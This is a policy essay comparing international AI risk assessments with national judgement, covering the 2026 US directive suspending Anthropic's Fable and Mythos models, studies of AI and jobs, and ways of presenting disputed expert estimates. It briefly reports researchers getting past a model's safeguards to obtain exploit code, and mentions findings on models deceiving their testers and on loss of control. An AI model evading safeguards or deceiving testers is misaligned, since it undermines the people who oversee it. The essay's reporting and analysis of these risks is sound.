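Disagreement between such closely connected groups can be more informative than agreement. The UN Panel took the evidence dilemma from Bengio's report but left out the danger of acting too early. Its writers evidently knew the fuller version, so a reader may reasonably ask why they omitted that danger.

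The overlap also helps the two bodies coordinate, which is why Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts and advisers. But they also advised the UN against relying on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that felt excluded from that report might then reject the UN's too. Sharing more people and sources makes coordination easier but makes a second opinion less useful to governments.

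### Objections to having several assessments

Running two assessments uses a lot of scarce expertise. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio's 2026 report, and the UN Panel's members then covered many of the same risks. Pouget and colleagues suggested a formal agreement under which the UN would request the independent report each year as material for its own. The UN Panel's preliminary report mentions no such agreement. Pouget and colleagues also point out that formal links are not essential, since the UK government commissioned the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and the UN later used it. But without some agreement, each group has to guess what the other will cover, so both can miss a subject like copyright.

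Governments might also pick whichever report suits them. A government that opposes new rules could quote Bengio's team on the danger of acting too early, and one that wants them could quote the UN Panel on the danger of waiting. But governments can quote a single report selectively too, and when there is a second report, their opponents can check the quotation against it.

Defenders of several assessments can also argue that a government that rejects one host may accept another. The evidence for this is mixed. Russia has no nominee on Bengio's report, but a Russian expert sits on the UN Panel. The United States objected to the UN's role but did not turn to Bengio's report instead. The UK government's notice still listed a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce as the American nominee in July 2025, but by February 2026 the United States no longer had one.

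The objection on behalf of small states is harder to answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Of the UN's 193 members, 164 had no nominee on Bengio's 2026 report. For a ministry with one official working on AI, a second assessment means more to read without any more influence. It could read the UN report alone if the UN Panel reliably passed on the important detail from Bengio's report, but on biological risks, at least, the Panel has so far passed on very little.

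The next editions should show whether dividing the work is worthwhile. It would be a good sign if one group found a mistake in the other's work and the other corrected it, or if the two agreed in advance who would cover copyright. If they instead published much the same findings from the same studies, governments would do better to put the experts' time into one report. The second Global Dialogue in May 2027 will be a chance to see how governments use the two reports. Delegates might use the UN report for the overview and Bengio's for technical detail, as a division of labour requires, or quote the two against each other on questions of fact. It will be especially useful to see whether delegates from countries without a nominee on Bengio's report use it at all.

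## The case for national judgement and sharing with chosen partners

Governments that rely on international assessments, whether one or two, let outsiders decide which findings deserve attention. Some governments and commentators would prefer that each government weigh the evidence itself and share sensitive findings only with partners it trusts. People who hold this view don't necessarily think AI is harmless. The United States, for example, voted against the UN Panel in February 2026, and four months later it restricted two AI models because officials considered them a security risk.

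### Why a government might refuse a common assessment

Soon after the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked the idea of copying the IPCC. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* lists criticisms of the climate panel: that its reports are too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to agree, and that governments fill its author teams with people who share their views. James Broughel, a senior fellow at the institute, warned in its *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that international bodies push scientists towards "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics. In Britain, Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) blames experts for some of the most misleading claims about AI. If that is right, a panel of experts is unlikely to correct them.

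If every government relies on the same report, they all make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments would each misjudge a question 10% of the time. If they all follow one assessment that is wrong equally often, all ten are wrong together 10% of the time. If they judge independently, one of them is still wrong on average, but the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion ($0.1^{10}$). Some government will almost always have the right answer and can point out the mistake. In practice the advantage is smaller, because officials everywhere read much the same research, and many governments lack their own experts and would be wrong far more often if they judged alone. Governments also have to explain their decisions so that others can learn from them.

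Scientists cannot settle which risks to assess from the evidence alone. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members, China urged them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a core issue. The American delegate spoke of technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Two panels, each following one of these priorities, could produce very different reports without making any factual errors. Even Tucker and colleagues, who want the UN to have a strong panel, could not tell how its members had ranked their subjects.

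A government may also hold evidence that it cannot safely publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Voters and parliament can remove a minister who fails to act on a real danger, but they cannot remove the chair of an international report. This accountability seems the best argument for national judgement, since it would still apply if the international scientists were always careful and fair.

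The Competitive Enterprise Institute's criticisms apply only partly to the assessments that governments created. Governments could not vote on the text of Bengio's report or choose its writers, and they don't approve the UN Panel's findings. The criticism of groupthink applies better, because Bengio had a leading role in both reports and the UN Panel did not record who disagreed with what. The Institute also criticises pessimism, but other critics accuse the IPCC of being too optimistic.

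An opinion article published by Fox News argues that it is hard to imagine China or the EU acting impartially towards American AI companies, and cites European fines on Amazon, Google and Meta. It also argues that markets cope better with rapid change than expert panels do, because no small group can take in all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. This second argument applies to officials in Washington as much as to scientists at the UN, so anyone who accepts it should also be wary of a national government that restricts an AI model.

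### What the United States has done

The first full International AI Safety Report named the US Department of Commerce. It came out in January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, so most of the work on it was done under Joe Biden. US officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared. Thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including the UK, China and the EU.

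The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. Officials may have disliked the findings, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Officials took part in the process by commenting on drafts, but the public does not know what they objected to.

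They were more open about the UN Panel. The United States did not force a vote when the General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later it asked for a vote on the appointment of the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour of the appointments, as did Russia and China (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*).

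Lauren Lovelace of the US mission objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would shape competition between states. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records no complaint from her about the scientists' expertise, and the Panel had not yet published any findings for her to dispute.

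The Trump administration does share information, but it was willing only to exchange warnings with China, its main rival, while it kept closer technical cooperation for friendly countries. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, in addition to the two countries' incident channel (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump immediately put a limit on this, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains (Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*).

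Trump's remarks on AI in November were mixed. He told CBS that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". The first wording would mean he opposes strong American rules as well as international ones. The second is easier to reconcile with what he told CBS and with his rejection of global control at the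 UN in September. Neither remark was about scientific reports, but as of early December the administration has given no public sign that it will support either assessment.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations to use in defending computer systems.

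A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that companies could refuse and that officials classified the threshold for which models the order covers. The order did not require a licence, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Then researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. One of them later told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" the company to cooperate, a remark Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

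Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

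In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published eighteen days later, gives a fuller account. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese model.

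Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process.

The government had another reason for the order. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. That could justify a short delay even if the Amazon finding was minor, though less so if attackers could already do the same things with other models. The government had not set out its evidence, so outsiders could not tell how much weight it had given each reason.

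They could not rule out a political motive either. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and some observers saw the directive as further punishment, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. The company had described an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a firm keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

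The public record of what Washington told allies is almost entirely about access. The UK asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). A Trump administration official called an exemption for any ally "completely illogical" in a New York Post story reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for one country.

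Two days after the order, the European Commission was still working out its practical effects and said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). It later negotiated with the White House to regain access. At a summit in France, representatives of several G7 countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick, according to TNW's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. RUSI says the leaders' meeting with Trump and the heads of AI companies did not deal with the directive itself.

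None of these accounts describes American officials showing another government the Amazon report or their own analysis of it. The UK had its own evidence because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. But this gave the UK no say in the decision, and the ban on foreign nationals then applied to British testers too.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt warnings about serious ways around their safeguards. Its announcement contains no such promises to other governments.

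The episode supports national judgement in one respect. The US government acted three days after the models' release, on a company's private finding that no international panel could have obtained and assessed in that time. But for everyone outside the United States, the Department of Commerce was a single authority whose reasoning was even harder to check than a published report's. Anthropic and outside security experts made the main public challenge to that reasoning. The challenge might have come sooner and been more persuasive if officials had shown their evidence to allied testers who already knew the model.

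Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process. They also think the UN Panel encourages such improvisation when it describes existing regulation as unfit for the most advanced models. A government can judge for itself in a more orderly way. The EU AI Office may also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in the EU AI Act. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process.

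### Other governments that want to decide for themselves

China's public position is very different from the American one. China voted for the UN Panel and backed Bengio's 2026 report, and Xi has called for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. But China applies its own binding rules to algorithms and generative AI, and it was content to discuss incidents with the United States through a private channel. Backing a report does not oblige a government to contribute what its own testers know, so China's support is a poor guide to how much evidence it would share.

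Ukraine shares the United States' distrust of rivals but not its objection to the UN. Its delegate told the General Assembly that the Panel's Russian-nominated expert managed a leading state-owned bank. Because Ukraine is at war with Russia, it has good reason to ask who helped write the Panel's findings.

In June several American allies were already moving towards more national control, and the directive strengthened their case. In its new AI strategy, Canada promises to strengthen sovereignty and build "new alliances among like-minded countries", as Bracy recounts. Two days after Anthropic shut the models down, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries should avoid relying too heavily on a few models (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). Earlier that month the European Commission had proposed measures to build up Europe's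 own AI and chip industries, and a group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" advanced model. Such projects may give governments more experts to call on, but governments will not learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

The G7 proposal for trusted partners was also a plan for selective access. Its supporters wanted the United States to include them among those partners, not to treat every country alike. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, came closer to asking for equal treatment when he called for "broad and inclusive" access at the same summit, DW reports.

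### Which replies meet the argument

Supporters of common assessments often start from the fact that AI harms cross borders. A UK government spokesperson made this point in September 2026, after Anthropic reportedly released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, and argued that no government could deal with such risks alone. TNW quotes the statement in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

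Someone can use a model built in one country to attack a hospital in another, and the hospital's government may not be on any country's list of partners. This is a good argument against a government keeping its evidence to itself or sharing it only with friends. But it doesn't show that governments should accept a common judgement of the evidence. Two governments can exchange warnings and still disagree about how serious they are, much as the United States and China intend to do.

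Another reply is that states without AI laboratories cannot judge alone. This does not apply to the United States, since the most advanced developers are American and the government has its own testers. It is a much more serious problem for recommending national judgement to all countries, because most would need a partner's help. Even well-equipped partners can lose that help. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the UK institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. That may be an exception, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such cases and calls any British strategy that depends on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

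A common report would give smaller states general knowledge about AI risks, which for many would be a great improvement, but it would not replace access to the models. A minister who had read all of Bengio's 2026 report would still not have known in June whether the Amazon finding justified the American order.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that the United States would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI. Foreign testers might find a flaw that American ones had missed. This argument should interest Washington because it accepts that each state should look after its own interests and gives even the leading country a reason to share.

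Supporters also point out that a report without recommendations binds nobody. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that a panel which stays out of policy avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. This answers Lovelace's complaint about regulation, because the UN Panel has no power to regulate and may not prescribe policy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute feared in 2023 that an international panel might one day gain the power to approve models before they reached the market. Neither assessment has acquired that power, but for 18 days the US government did require a licence for foreigners to use two American models.

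But a report can influence governments without binding them, and its supporters hope it will. Once most delegations treat a finding as settled, a government that doubts it has to argue against a document that everyone else is quoting. Sceptics of consensus therefore have reason to worry, even if the report makes no recommendations. Publishing dissent, as Bengio's 2024 interim edition did with Ireland's objection, would address that worry more than leaving out recommendations does.

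## Whether the same findings can serve governments with different interests

A government can welcome an international assessment but find that it describes other countries' problems. Most AI research comes from rich, English-speaking countries, so a report that summarises it faithfully will have the same gaps. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, pointed to its practical approaches, such as evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called open models and fair access to computing power and data essential. A ministry without these could accept everything in the report about risk but be unable to do much about the risks.

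### Gaps in the research

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concedes most of this criticism. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion. Economists have mostly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and the Panel warns that policies based on their results may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

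The gap exists partly because researchers in poorer countries have fewer AI users to study. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In the plenary transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Ressa gave delegates in Geneva an example of what English-language research misses. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which between seven and nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". No test in English would have revealed these errors. The example supports the demand for local research, but it also shows that a global report can include such research once somebody has done it.

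The Panel's figure of 118 countries absent from the major discussions of AI governance describes a different gap, in who negotiates rather than where researchers work. The Geneva meeting narrowed that gap. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so most of the 118 must have attended. But fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and attending the meeting does not give a country studies of AI in its own schools or hospitals.

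*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary on the panel's report from Fudan University in China, argues that countries in the global South should jointly build the evidence, not just be assessed. They would need computing power, data and places to test models, and they would also need to benefit from the results. A government that supplies data and gets little back may stop supplying it, as Indonesia did with bird-flu virus samples in 2007.

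### Two studies of AI and jobs

A government may learn little about its own country from even a careful study of another country. The UN Panel reports that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. It also reports that Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister who read only one of these results would plan very differently depending on which one it was.

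The American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, a large payroll company. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations within the same firms, so that one firm's bad year would not distort the result. Employment declined among young workers in the most exposed occupations, but older workers in those occupations did not see a similar decline.

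For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 exposed occupations, on whether they used AI chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after the tools arrived. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than one or two per cent.

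Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 15% fall among them would reduce total employment there by only 1.2% ($0.08 \times 0.15$), which could easily be missed in an average across all ages. The Danish researchers also surveyed people who already had jobs, so their comparison would largely miss graduates whom firms decided not to hire. The American records also run later, into 2025, when the technology was better and more firms were using it.

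The Panel goes further and treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology produces different outcomes in different institutional environments. That may well be true, but these two studies cannot establish it, because they differ in method as well as country. Danish employers can hire and fire fairly easily, so job protection is not an obvious explanation for the difference. The American decline may also have other causes, such as a wider fall in demand for junior programmers after the pandemic hiring boom, which comparing workers within firms does not rule out.

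The 15% figure is of little use as a forecast for a labour minister in Peru. The Panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis which found that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI. It also cites evidence from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that exposure in Latin America is greatest among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. The minister could reasonably decide to start collecting data on young graduates in Lima.

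Findings about the technology itself apply more widely. In 2026 an AI model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the flaw was the same in every country that used the software. Findings about benefits often depend partly on local conditions. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. The Panel adds that an existing care network made sure patients got treatment. A health ministry without such a network could buy the same software and prevent very little blindness. This suggests that global assessments should state the conditions under which a result held, so that governments can check whether they meet them.

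### One finding in the hands of four users

Even when governments agree that a finding applies to them, they may want to do opposite things about it. For example, developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, and they cannot take it back afterwards. The UN Panel counts this as an advantage, because the developer cannot revoke a country's access, and also as a danger, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither see misuse nor stop it.

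A state with leading AI laboratories has reason to worry about models that can't be withdrawn once they are published. The US order of June 2026 took effect quickly because Anthropic ran Fable and Mythos itself and could switch them off. The same order to a company that had already published its model would have achieved almost nothing. US officials might therefore want to examine powerful models before anyone publishes them. But such a state may also want other countries to build on its models, and those countries will find the models more attractive if they can't lose access to them. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants at a July meeting of AI policy experts suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity through open models than through diplomatic commitments. They also noticed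 Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

For a state that relies on open models, the same permanence is a reason to choose them. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the Geneva meeting that open software, data and models could reduce dependency and lower costs. Dependency was a practical concern, because Anthropic's foreign customers had lost access to two models only weeks earlier. But no company abroad will be watching for misuse of the copies on the state's territory, so its government would have to do the monitoring itself. The Panel finds that countries in the global South often have little capacity to do so.

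For a regulator such as the EU AI Office, the useful checks are those made before release, because ordering a company to withdraw or repair a product does little about copies that other people have already downloaded. Developers cannot see how people use those copies, so the regulator should also treat a small number of reported incidents involving an open model as weak evidence that the model is safe.

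A security agency would assume that hostile groups will keep any dangerous model they obtain, and would focus on defence. The Panel reports that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its developers began using advanced AI to look for flaws. An agency would want to know how soon open models will be able to find flaws this well, because that is roughly how long defenders have to repair other software. It might also want to use open models itself, since it can run them on its own machines without revealing its questions to a company.

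### Disagreement about facts and about aims

These four users could all accept the finding and still recommend different rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists governments' differing priorities as an obstacle to cooperation, along with differences in development and capacity. Better evidence can remove some, but not all, of these disagreements.

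A finding can lead two governments with different interests to the same decision if the risk it reports is below the limit each would tolerate, or above both limits. Suppose a government will allow the release of an open model if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. If it values the benefit at $B$ and the damage from one serious misuse at $H$, it will tolerate a probability of misuse of up to $B/H$. A country that depends on open models might tolerate 10%, and a country with good alternatives only 2%. If researchers estimated the probability at 1%, both would allow the release, and at 20% both would oppose it. At 5%, the first would allow it and the second would oppose it, even if both fully trusted the researchers.

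Shared findings can settle a dispute between governments with different interests if the evidence is clear enough to convince both, but it seldom is. Researchers still have to establish how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do, and whether developers can build safeguards that survive tampering. Good answers to these factual questions might change some governments' minds. One way to find out is to ask negotiators beforehand which result would change their position. If a delegation cannot name one, more research is unlikely to persuade it.

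### What governments said in Geneva

Governments had different aims before they read the Panel's report. Consultations for the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc, used the report to support that priority. In a statement on 6 July, the Group said that the report "confirms, through scientific evidence" many concerns developing countries had raised. It highlighted the findings that computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated and that countries differ greatly in their ability to govern AI. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for money, training and technology. The statement accepts the need for safe AI and human oversight but does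 not mention the Panel's findings on loss of control or on models that deceive their testers. India belongs to the bloc, and Vaishnaw's foreword had similarly linked safety and access five months earlier.

The bloc also spoke for China, which made its own remarks at a session on AI divides. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), Jia wanted the UN to be the main channel for cooperation and the work to focus on capacity-building. He defended countries' right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Many small states would support this principle, which also suits China because it wants them to choose Chinese models. The summary does not mention the Panel's report.

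The EU spoke more about the Panel itself. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Commission's Roberto Viola said that governments were making consequential decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He said the Panel would give them "a factual baseline", as long as it could work free of outside pressure. Richer and poorer states had clashed over that independence when they designed the Panel. Viola also defended the EU's rules, under which it intervenes where risks are high. A government with such rules benefits when others accept the evidence of risk, as the Group of 77 does when they accept the evidence of inequality.

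The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and a use of AI that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. This was consistent with what Michael Kratsios, the head of Strickland's office, had said in New Delhi that February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled Vice President Vance's attempt a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios also said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. These objections concern aims and authority, so an administration could hold them while accepting all of the Panel's science.

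None of these statements disputed a finding. That is encouraging, but a government that does not plan to act on a report has no need to dispute it. According to the United Nations transcript, only Luxembourg, Lesotho and the Group of 77 mentioned the report among the first ten countries and blocs to speak after the Panel's presentation. Most of the speakers had three to five minutes and had probably prepared their remarks in advance, so the omissions show at most that the report had not yet become a standard reference.

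Some governments that put development first also showed signs of interest in safety evidence. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, asked countries to share data from safety tests and tools for assessing risk. A government may want both better access to AI and better evidence of its dangers, though the ranking of priorities in the consultations could suggest that it had to choose.

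### Laws and policies that draw on the reports

Laws are better evidence of influence than diplomatic praise, which commits a government to little. The clearest example is California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. According to the summary of the July meeting by Tanner and colleagues, its reporting rules cover four categories of risk and draw on the International AI Safety Report and a report for the state. The US government declined to back the 2026 edition, but California, home to several of the leading American laboratories, had already used the series.

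Participants at the same meeting said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) also appear in Chinese AI law. Lawmakers in California and Beijing may therefore both have found the report useful, though the speakers were anonymous and the summary does not name the Chinese provisions. Common categories would make it easier to compare incidents across borders. But lawmakers can adopt these categories without accepting the report's assessment of how likely or serious each risk is.

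The UN Panel's report is too recent to have shaped much legislation. Lesotho's deputy prime minister welcomed it and said that the country's AI policy broadly matched the priorities it supports, but the policy dates from 2025, so the report cannot have prompted it. The report may still help the government defend the policy or raise money for it. Some participants at the July meeting thought the report had helped the UN extend its discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

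### When assessments influence governments

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in environmental policy. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and colleagues examined cases ranging from acid rain in Europe to seasonal climate forecasts in Zimbabwe. They found that an assessment tends to influence people who consider it relevant to their own decisions, scientifically credible and legitimate. By legitimate they meant that the process was fair and considered the concerns of those it affected.

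Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so one report can persuade one government but not another. Efforts to make an assessment more legitimate can also make it less credible, as in the dispute over government control of the UN Panel. Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the difference in how audiences respond to the process that produced the assessment, especially whether its intended users took part.

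India's experience with climate research shows both the value and the limits of taking part. Around 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's rice fields released about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. Indian scientists then measured emissions in the fields and found the total was about 4 million. Their work corrected a large factual error, and Indian officials had good reason to put more trust in figures that their own scientists had helped to produce. But the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain also raised an objection that measurement could not settle. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), they argued that it was unjust to treat methane from subsistence farming like carbon dioxide from cars in rich countries.

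The AI assessments face different problems with different governments. Many small states see the UN Panel as legitimate because its members come from every region, but its evidence on jobs or schools may have little relevance to them. The US administration denies that the UN is the right place for the work, so better studies from Africa would probably not change its position. The EU appears to be satisfied on all three counts, so it is the easiest audience, and its acceptance tells us the least about whether the same findings can serve other governments.

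The most promising arrangement would combine a common account of what AI systems can do with studies of their effects in each country, all done by the same method. The Panel's members seem well placed to encourage this, since they come from 37 countries. But unless somebody else pays for the studies, governments that cannot afford them will continue to rely on American and Danish results.

Researchers could test part of this by running the American payroll analysis on employment records from Denmark and from a middle-income country such as Brazil. If the results were similar across countries, one finding about jobs could serve many governments, but if they differed widely, each government would need its own finding.

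A harder test is whether governments accept findings that are inconvenient to them. A state that depends on open models might agree to testing before release and cite the Panel's warning about those models, even though the tests would delay its access. The United States might lift a restriction because a shared assessment showed that foreigners could already do the same things with other models. If a government officially cited the finding as a reason for even one such decision, that would be better evidence of acceptance than many speeches welcoming the report. If governments still cite only the findings that suit them after several more editions, it will be fair to conclude that the shared evidence has not changed what they do.

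## How contested findings should be presented

A government learns very little from being told only that experts disagree about a finding. It also needs to know how far apart the experts are, how many hold each view, and why. How much of this detail an assessment includes can change what a government does, even if no expert changes their mind.

### Forty experts and one decision

Suppose a panel of 40 experts estimates the chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years. Ten put it at 1%, twenty at 10% and ten at 40%. The disaster would cost a country 100 billion euros, and its government could prevent it by spending 12 billion now. The money is well spent if the chance is above 12%.

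Every expert accepts that the chance is at least 1%, so a panel that printed only what all its members accept would report 1%. The median estimate is 10%. The mean is higher, because the ten most worried experts pull it up:

$$\frac{10 \times 1\% + 20 \times 10\% + 10 \times 40\%}{40} = 15.25\%$$

The government would act on the mean but not on the median, and certainly not on the agreed floor.

If officials have no reason to trust one group of experts more than another, the mean is the best guide to this decision because it gives the expected loss (15.25 billion euros). But the mean depends heavily on who sits on the panel. With five fewer experts at 40% and five more at 1%, it would be about 10.4%, and the government would not spend the money. The median is harder to shift, which can also be a weakness. If the ten most worried experts saw alarming new evidence and raised their estimates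 from 40% to 80%, the median would still be 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 8.7% here.

| Method | What the panel might print | What a reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only what all accept | "The chance is at least 1%" | That 30 of the 40 put it at least ten times higher |
| Majority view with dissent notes | "Most experts say 10% or less", with notes from those who say more | That just as many say 10% or more |
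| Confidence language | "The disaster is unlikely" | Whether the chance is above or below 12% |
| Ranges and scenarios | "Between 1% and 40%", or a description of three possible futures | Where most of the estimates lie |
| Expert survey | "Median 10%, mean 15.25%" | Why the experts disagree |
| Rival positions side by side | The best argument for each of the three estimates | How many experts accept each argument |

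The majority view is especially easy to slant. Thirty experts say 10% or less and thirty say 10% or more, so a writer could truthfully use either as the headline.

Real surveys show the same gap between median and mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI will have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. For a question about extinction or a similarly severe outcome caused by people failing to control AI systems, the median was 10%, although that outcome is, if anything, narrower, so the wording of the question mattered about as much as the choice of average.

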